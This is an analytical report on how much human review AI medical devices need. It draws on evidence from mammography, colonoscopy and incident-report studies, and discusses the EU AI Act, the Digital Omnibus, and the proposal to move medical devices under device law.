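In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany, where two radiologists continued to read every mammogram. In this study, called PRAIM, the software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists only after they had judged an examination unsuspicious, and only if the software had classified it as highly suspicious.

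After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which Eisemann and colleagues believe the radiologists would otherwise have missed.

Radiologists in the study also corrected the software in the other direction, by finding cancers in examinations it had tagged as normal. The software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal in the AI group. After disagreements, radiologists discussed 8,032 of these in a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 7,700 examinations and every 95 recalls. Radiologists took 39 seconds on average to read an examination tagged as normal, so one radiologist would need about 84 hours to find each of those cancers, and adding a second radiologist would double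 the total reading time.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with the control group, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers and recalled 15% fewer women. This is a good reason to test such a scheme, but nobody has tried it on these women. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

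The comparison between the AI and control groups is less reliable than in MASAI, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. They could already see in their worklist which examinations the software had classified as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first had no synchronised zoom. This left the control group with more of the examinations likely to contain cancer.

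Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0, a difference of about 8%. The researchers obtained the 17.6% figure by weighting the examinations according to which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The result held in several alternative analyses. But weighting cannot correct for factors the researchers did not record, such as a radiologist choosing the AI viewer whenever an image looked difficult. The researchers' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

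More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Women with this diagnosis may have surgery they do not need, so the higher detection rate does not necessarily mean an equally large benefit.

ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues also discuss, comes closer to varying the amount of human review. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus AI also did better than conventional reading. The second radiologist may therefore still improve results, but a health service has to weigh that benefit against what the radiologist could do elsewhere.

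### When people and AI do worse together

In experiments on a much wider range of tasks, adding a human check often produced worse results than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations it analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a doctor using diagnostic software usually does.

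The results below are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 |
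| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance. The losses on decision tasks matter more for medical devices, because most of these devices help someone choose between a few options, such as whether or not to recall a patient.

One set of experiments shows why relative ability matters. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews, and people and the AI together were right about 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. People were right about 81% of the birds, and the combination was right about 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. That would fit the invented skin lesion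 example, in which review by dermatologists helped and review by lay users did harm.

These averages are not enough to tell whether human review makes patients safer, because many participants were students or online workers and the experiments mostly counted all errors equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a few fatal mistakes.

More capable AI has not removed the problem. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people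 and AI handled different parts of a task. In MASAI, for example, the software sorted examinations and radiologists read them.

Another explanation for the losses is that participants rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where the AI explained its outputs, *g* was +0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, the result suggests hospitals should tell reviewers how their cases turned out.

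A hospital could also keep the reviewer from seeing the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases by people and AI systems. The mixed groups were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours combining independent judgements over giving people AI advice. However, each case then needs a complete human reading, so this form of oversight saves no time.

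Healthcare studies are more favourable to human–AI teams, but few followed patients. Most of the 140 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits, usually measured by performance on a short task. In the simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI did not perform significantly better or worse than the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

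### Colonoscopy: can oversight weaken the skill it needs?

A reviewer has to be able to do at least part of the task without the AI, and routine use of AI might erode that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, the doctors had software that marks possible growths for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

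Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before they began using the AI software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less attentively without it.

Other explanations are possible. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any growths the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

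A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
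| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last period, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 31% lower, falls outside that range. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but disappear once doctors work without AI again.

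That would help little in a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors need to notice what the software misses while they are using it. Occasional days without AI may not be enough to maintain this skill either, because the Polish doctors had many such days. A hospital that relies on the skill would do better to measure it regularly, for example by tracking detection rates on days when the software is off. If those rates fall, more review by the same doctors would not restore the protection the hospital had assumed.

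### What safety reports can show

Trials are too small to reveal many rare failures, so researchers also study incident reports, which the FDA collects in a database called MAUDE. An analysis led by David Lyell covered 266 safety events with AI devices over six years, according to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Some events involved the device itself, such as errors in its algorithm or in acquiring data. Others involved how people used the device or what they used it for, and these were more likely to harm patients.

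In one example from Macquarie University, people having a heart attack recorded their own ECG with a consumer device, which reported a normal heart rhythm. The device could not detect heart attacks and its manufacturer did not claim that it could, but some users delayed seeking care. The output may have been correct, so neither fixing the algorithm nor asking users to check the result more carefully would have helped. A message that a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack might have helped.

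The finding about use could partly reflect which problems get reported. Manufacturers must report certain problems, while *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that reports from patients and clinicians are voluntary. A patient who misreads a result and comes to no harm has little reason to tell the FDA, so the reported use problems may be the worst ones. The database also cannot show how common any problem is, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

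Many reports contain too little detail to identify a cause. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices and found that 108 were potentially related to the AI and another 148 did not contain enough information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that entries were often missing, vague or misleading, and that the database leaves out the data manufacturers used to train and validate their models.

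Errors that pass through human review are especially likely to be missing from reports. If a radiologist accepts a wrong "normal" result from the software and the patient's cancer appears two years later, probably nobody will connect the cancer with the software. Reports can therefore reveal kinds of failure that a manufacturer should plan for, but they cannot show whether more review would have prevented them.

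### Screening, emergencies and real-time treatment

The effect of adding a reviewer depends on how long the patient can wait and how soon the reviewer learns of a mistake. The device's purpose largely determines both.

| Purpose | Time for a second look | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | Days | Often months or years later |
| Emergency alert | Minutes | Often within hours or days |
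| Automatic insulin dosing | Almost none for each dose | Usually within hours |

**Screening** is the best setting for a second review because a few days' delay rarely matters. But most examinations are normal, so a reviewer spends most of the time confirming correct results. PRAIM suggests that a second review is most useful where the software and a radiologist disagree. Radiologists also get feedback slowly, which makes it hard to learn which of the software's results to distrust unless the screening programme sends them the interval cancers from examinations they read.

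For an emergency alert, the value of review depends on what the alert triggers. Suppose, hypothetically, that software sends 100 stroke alerts, 60 of them correct, and a doctor who checks them first rejects 32 of the 40 false alarms and 3 of the correct alerts. The check spares 32 patients an unnecessary response, but it delays the response for 57 patients who need it and denies it to 3 others who do. The check does more harm than good if the response is only to move a scan to the top of the list, but it is probably essential if the response is a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital could let the alert summon the stroke team at once and have a doctor read the scan while the team prepares.

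*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital data to study software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the software's positive results, but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists varied widely, with some rejecting half and others almost none. The number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, but diagnostic speed and patient mortality did not change.

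The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a good tool or that they had stopped checking it. We cannot tell which from mortality, because many other things affect it. Follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot and the software had not, both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

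Real-time treatment, as with the insulin pump and surgical robot described earlier, leaves the least time to review individual decisions. More oversight can still help before or after each decision. For example, a clinic could review a pump wearer's glucose readings every month and tighten the pump's dose limits if the readings fall too low at night.

### A trial that randomises oversight

None of these studies gave every patient the same AI and varied only how much people checked it. *From Tool to Teammate* came close on a small scale by randomising whether clinicians consulted an AI system before or after forming their own diagnosis. Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources, and those who consulted it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. However, the trial varied the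 order of review rather than the amount, and it measured diagnostic scores on test cases.

A trial in breast screening could use the same software for everyone and randomly assign women to three levels of human oversight. In the first group, two radiologists would read every mammogram. In the second, one radiologist would read those with low risk scores and two would read the rest. In the third, radiologists would read only a random sample of the lowest-scoring mammograms, as an audit. The researchers would compare interval cancers, unnecessary recalls and radiologists' hours.

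Such a trial would need about 300,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers. This assumes that there is no real difference between the groups and that interval cancers are as common as in MASAI's AI group. MASAI had about 53,000 women per group, and met its target partly because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. Three groups would require 900,000 women. PRAIM included about half that number at 12 sites in 20 months, so a large national programme or several countries together could run the trial.

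The researchers should also randomise some whole clinics, because radiologists who worked at all three levels of oversight could carry habits from one level to another. Budzyń and colleagues raise this problem for earlier colonoscopy trials, which may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors who used it had become worse without it. Regular tests without AI, using mammograms with known outcomes, would show whether any level of oversight was weakening the radiologists' skill.

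Devices with other purposes need their own trials. For stroke software, hospitals could randomise whether an alert calls the stroke team immediately or only after a doctor has confirmed it, then compare disability and unnecessary treatment. For insulin systems, each wearer could spend several weeks with a low limit on unconfirmed doses and several with a higher one, in random order. Researchers would compare glucose control, dangerous lows and night-time waking. If the lower limit prevented no dangerous lows and woke people more often, the manufacturer would have good reason to raise it.

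## Who should set the level: AI law, device law, standards or hospitals

Even if a trial showed that one radiologist per mammogram is as safe as two, someone would have to turn that finding into a requirement. In the EU, the legislator, the standards organisations, the manufacturer, the notified body and the hospital each decide part of the level of oversight. Since late 2025, the EU institutions have been debating whether the duty to provide oversight should come from the AI Act or from device law.

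### What each body can decide now

| Who | What they can decide | What they cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council | The general duty, or an exact level, as for biometric identification | Details of products that nobody has designed yet |
| European Commission | Guidelines, and limits on duplicated requirements | A lower overall level of protection |
| Standards organisations | Methods that manufacturers can follow to show compliance | Binding rules, since manufacturers may use other methods |
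| Manufacturer | Intended purpose, users, built-in measures, and measures for the hospital | Who is on duty in a particular hospital |
| Notified body | Whether the manufacturer's plan and evidence justify a certificate | The plan itself |
| Hospital | Which staff oversee the device, and any extra checks | Less oversight than the instructions require |

The manufacturer has the most influence over the level of oversight. Suppose the maker of the mammography software writes in its instructions that a radiologist must read each image before opening the software's marks. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body examines this measure as part of the assessment that device law already requires. It may ask for further evidence or tests, so it could refuse a certificate if the company relies on radiologists to find cancers the software does not mark but has never measured how many they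 find.

The hospital can then add to the manufacturer's measures, for example by having a second radiologist read images of dense breasts. It can't have a radiographer read the images instead, even if the department is short of staff, because Article 26 requires it to follow the manufacturer's instructions. The images have to wait until a radiologist is available.

This arrangement is weak because nobody has all the relevant knowledge. The manufacturer knows how its model fails, while the hospital knows how many images its radiologists read in an hour. Oversight that worked in the manufacturer's study may fail in a department with twice the workload. The hospital must report a suspected risk, but only the manufacturer can change the instructions for everyone.

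### The draft standard on human oversight

A European standard could make these decisions more consistent. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, has a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the AI Act address the same three subjects. They belong together in practice because the instructions should help a hospital recognise warning signs in the logs.

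The prefix "pr" marks the document as a draft. Manufacturers can use a draft as a guide, but it gives them no presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a product meets a legal requirement because it follows the corresponding standard. This presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard is meant for all kinds of high-risk AI, including software that ranks job applicants and software that reads mammograms. A standard this general could help manufacturers describe their oversight measures and check that they work, but it could hardly specify what share of the cancers the software fails to mark a radiologist should find.

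It may also leave gaps in the general requirements. In its *Q&A* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital technology companies, expects JTC 21's standards to cover the AI Act's requirements only partially. It reports that the Commission has signalled that many of the standards will not give a presumption of conformity. If that happens with prEN 18229-1, notified bodies will have to judge more of each manufacturer's oversight plan themselves, and could reach different conclusions about similar products.

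A separate standard for medical devices could fill some of the gaps. An addition to Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations for documents that help companies comply with the Act and product law together. A document for medical devices could set out how to test whether users catch errors, including how many users to recruit and how many wrong outputs to show them, though the pass mark would still have to depend on the device.

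### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to the devices they cover. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, for which the requirements must be applied through the product laws instead. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take these requirements into account when it adopts future technical rules for such products.

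The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. During the negotiations, Parliament wanted to move all the laws in Section A to Section B and adopted this position by a large majority on 26 March, as Medical Device Network reported. The member states refused, and the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) records that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change.

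The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the industry association MedTech Europe, reports that the deal exempted industrial AI after sustained pressure from Germany, but did not exempt medical devices. Machinery therefore moved to Section B, while devices stayed in Section A. Parliament approved the deal in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

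Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the high-risk requirements will apply to device manufacturers from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had proposed a conditional start date, but the legislators preferred a fixed date. Article 14 will therefore apply on that day even if prEN 18229-1 isn't ready.

Many devices will not have to comply even then. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's requirements cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company that launches its mammography software in July 2028 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14, and hospitals using it would not have the duties in Article 26.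 Retraining the model might count as a significant change, which gives the company a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes, and these may include devices for some public hospitals.

#### Could the Commission switch off Article 14?

To reduce duplication, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block) by 2 August 2027. These acts will specify where companies can follow product law instead of particular requirements in the AI Act. The Commission may limit provisions including Article 14, but not Article 26.

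The Commission can limit an AI Act requirement only if product law already provides an equivalent or higher level of protection and the limitation does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides. For risk management and instructions for use, the Commission could probably show this for much of the text, since Annex I of the MDR has similar requirements. Showing it for human oversight would be harder, because the MDR does not expressly require oversight. Its rules on use error and alarms do not mention automation bias or require that a person be able to disregard an output. The Commission could perhaps relieve manufacturers of documenting the same alarm twice, but it would struggle to justify setting aside Article 14 as a whole.

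That could change if the legislator added an oversight requirement to the MDR. The Commission could then limit the overlapping parts of Article 14 while devices remained in Section A and hospitals kept their duties under Article 26. The power lasts until July 2031, so the Commission could probably still use it after a reform of device law.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, would amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B, reopening a question the Omnibus settled. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the proposal "a disruptive shift".

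Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, little of the Act applies to products in Section B except the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions and the final provisions. Devices would still be "high-risk", but the label would have almost no direct consequences. The table lists some of the duties that would no longer apply, alongside what device law already requires.

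| Duty that would no longer apply directly | Nearest rule in device law |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A similar process in Annex I of the MDR |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Instructions that specify the intended users and remaining risks |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | No express duty, though the rules on use error, alarms and lay users cover part of it |
| Competent overseers and monitoring by the hospital (Article 26) | No comparable duty on hospitals |
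| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Instructions that specify any special training users need |

Emergency triage software might be an exception. It can be high-risk under Annex III of the Act as well as under Article 6(1), but Article 2(2) mentions only systems classified under Article 6(1). A hospital could therefore argue that it no longer had duties under Article 26 for such software, and a patient's lawyer could argue that it still did. The final text should state whether those duties apply.

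The proposal would empower the Commission to lay down specific rules on AI, so it could write equivalent requirements into device law. For example, it could add a section on human oversight to Annex I of the MDR, with the five abilities in Article 14(4) and separate provisions for lay users. But the German Medical Association objects that the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account". The Commission could consider Article 14 and then decide that the existing rules on use error were sufficient.

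The Omnibus gives machinery a firmer guarantee by requiring the Commission to write the relevant high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Copying this model for devices would answer much of the German doctors' objection. However, the provisions that the Commission must reflect for machinery do not include Article 26, so the same wording would leave hospitals without any duty to assign competent overseers.

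A delegated act may not be able to fill that gap. Under the EU treaties, the legislator can delegate only non-essential elements of a law. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and others who supply devices, so imposing staffing and monitoring duties on every hospital would arguably change an essential element. If Parliament and the Council want those duties in device law, it would be safest to add them themselves.

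### Where Parliament and the Council stand

Parliament's health committee adopted a text on 3 December 2026 that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS. TÜV-Verband that day criticised exemptions from the AI Act, among other things. The committee's text therefore seems to take devices out of at least part of the Act. The full Parliament has yet to vote on it, but the large majority for a similar move in March suggests that it could pass.

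In April the Council's members rejected a move for every sector in Section A, but by June, when the Council reported on the device reform, several delegations supported a single framework for AI devices. These positions may be consistent, since a government might accept an exception for medical devices but not for toys and lifts. Some delegations wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. Delegations also questioned several of the reform's other proposed powers for the Commission to amend definitions and annexes, which the Council's lawyers were examining.

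EU health ministers have since agreed on a common position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. In its statement of 8 December 2026, *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomes parts of the position but warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements. If TÜV-Verband's description is accurate, both institutions will enter negotiations willing to reduce the AI Act's requirements for devices. They may still differ on how much to reduce them and what should replace them.

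MedTech Europe points out that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal reaffirmed that the AI Act should apply across sectors. But the Commission's device reform would make medical devices an exception.

### The case for one device-specific route

Supporters of the move argue that nobody can judge an AI system's risk to a patient separately from the device. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Alexander Olbrechts of MedTech Europe gives the example of continuous glucose monitors (Olbrechts, 2026). Whether such a monitor warns its wearer early enough depends on the sensor, the algorithm and how fast glucose can fall. An assessor who knows the clinical context can judge this better than one who knows only AI.

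The industry also wants to avoid duplicate assessments. Olbrechts describes a company whose AI software helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so he thinks a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. He insists that requirements such as human oversight would remain, and that notified bodies would assess them under device law.

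There may also be too few notified bodies to run the present system. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate by TEAM-NB, the notified bodies' association, that only about 20 of the 44 for medical devices plan to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose notified body doesn't apply would have to find another, and could miss its launch date. The concern is reasonable, but the number of bodies alone doesn't measure how serious the shortage would be, because the 20 might include the largest organisations.

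The Omnibus deals with only part of this problem. It lets existing device notified bodies assess AI requirements for now if authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both designations where device law provides for one. But a recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before Article 14 applies to devices. Any body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could then be unable to certify new AI devices.

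Other parts of the industry's case are weaker. DIGITALEUROPE says manufacturers must run two separate conformity assessments, but Article 43(3) places the AI Act's requirements inside the device assessment, as DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges later in the same paper. It also complains that, without standards, companies that could have assessed their own products will have to pay for an outside assessment. That may matter for some products, but not for medical devices, because a device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if a notified body already has to assess it.

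The pathology example also omits the most important issue for oversight, whether pathologists notice when the software is wrong. Requiring tests of this would add a meaningful safety check, whichever law contained the requirement.

### The case for keeping the AI Act's duties

Health Action International is mainly worried about timing. Hospitals already use AI devices, and its briefing argues that copying the AI Act's safeguards into device law would make those safeguards depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would contain. The briefing opposed Parliament's amendments to the Omnibus, but the argument applies equally to the device reform.

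DIGITALEUROPE replies that the present route is also slow, because standards and notified bodies aren't ready. It expects any further delay to be negligible, since the Commission could use delegated acts rather than new laws. This is a fair answer to an estimate from the testing industry, which the paper also reports, that the move could leave a regulatory vacuum for five to ten years. But if the reform becomes law in the second quarter of 2027, as the Commission expects, the Commission would have only 13 to 16 months to draft rules on oversight, consult on them and get them past Parliament and the Council before August 2028.

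MedTech Europe shares some of this concern. Olbrechts calls the transition risk "real" and wants specific AI requirements in Annex I of the MDR, with clear application dates. He also admits that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI. A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the move in principle but predicted a "disorderly transition". Both sides have reason to support a fixed deadline, and the critics' objection would be much weaker if the final text included one.

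A deadline for manufacturers would not answer the objection about hospitals. Health Action International points out that many risks of medical AI arise when clinicians use it, while device law concentrates on manufacturers. For example, a department might buy the mammography software and give its radiologists half the usual time per image. Even if the manufacturer's instructions were excellent, without Article 26 no EU rule on AI would require the hospital to give those radiologists the support they need to oversee the software. National laws and professional duties might, though they vary by country.

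TÜV-Verband objects to losing AI-specific rules while testing continues. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it warned that the device reform could serve as a pretext for a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of a whole sector from the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE reports that TÜV-Verband's affiliate, TÜV AI.Lab, found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 product laws it examined. It replies that this describes the laws before the Commission has added anything to them. That is true, but it means that any AI-specific requirements in those 11 laws would depend on what the Commission adds.

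Both sides have money at stake. TÜV-Verband represents organisations that sell testing and certification, as DIGITALEUROPE points out, while DIGITALEUROPE and MedTech Europe represent companies that pay for it. Health Action International and the doctors' associations have no such financial interest. A hospital federation joined them in defending the Act, even though the organisations it represents would have less work without Article 26.

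### Two questions that the dispute runs together

Whether the level of oversight should vary between devices is a separate question from which law should require it, because AI law and device law could each set either one level for all devices or different levels.

| | In the AI Act | In device law |
|---|---|---|
| Level varies by device | Article 14 as it stands | A new duty in Annex I to derive oversight from the device's purpose, users and risks |
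| Same level for every device | A rule like the two-person check for biometrics | A new duty in Annex I for a doctor to review every output |

MedTech Europe's argument that risk is inseparable from the device supports the first row, but it does not show that devices should leave the AI Act, because Article 14 already lets the level of oversight vary by device. Health Action International argues for clear and timely duties, but these need not set the same level for every device. Someone can oppose uniform review without supporting the move to Section B, and someone who favours a common minimum could accept the move if device law contained that minimum.

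The choice of law also affects who has duties. The AI Act is clearly better for oversight in hospitals, because device law has no counterpart to Article 26. Device law has an advantage for patients at home, who have no deployer, because the MDR already sets requirements for devices used by lay people. A good oversight duty in Annex I could set out what a manufacturer must do when the patient is the only overseer.

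The choice also affects how easily oversight can become stricter. In March, Parliament proposed that the Commission's rules for individual sectors "shall not go beyond the requirements laid down in" the AI Act, as DIGITALEUROPE notes. The aim was to keep the sectors consistent. But if device law adopted the same limit, a manufacturer could argue that the Commission had no power to require a study of whether users catch errors, since Article 14 does not mention one. The Commission could answer that such a study only tests whether oversight is effective, which Article 14 does require. A clause allowing device-specific requirements would avoid this dispute.

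Keeping devices in Section A while adding an oversight duty to the MDR would combine most of the advantages. Hospitals would keep their duties, lay users would get rules that suit them, and the Commission could use its new power to remove overlaps. Notified bodies would still need a second designation, so the industry would probably oppose this option. If devices move to Section B, the reform itself should contain an oversight duty for manufacturers, duties for hospitals and a start date no later than August 2028.

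### What would settle which law applies

This question depends on what the legislator and the Commission decide, so no experiment can settle it. The main decisions are due before Article 14 starts to apply to devices.

| Date | Decision or deadline | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Full Parliament votes on the device reform, before a final deal with the Council | The deal decides whether devices move to Section B |
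| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law | Explain how one risk management process can serve both laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts on duplicated requirements | May limit parts of Article 14, but not Article 26 |
| 28 January 2028 | Device notified bodies must have applied for designation under the AI Act | Shows whether the estimate of 20 was right |
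| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to devices | Never happens if devices move to Section B first |

The most important text is the final version of the device reform. If it deletes the MDR and IVDR from Section A, much depends on whether it says the Commission "shall" adopt rules on human oversight or only gives it the power to do so. For manufacturers, a binding instruction with a date, like the one for machinery, would make the change of law fairly harmless. The reform itself would also need to require hospitals to assign competent overseers and monitor the device. Without that requirement, the move would reduce patients' protection even if the Commission copied Article 14 into device law word for word.
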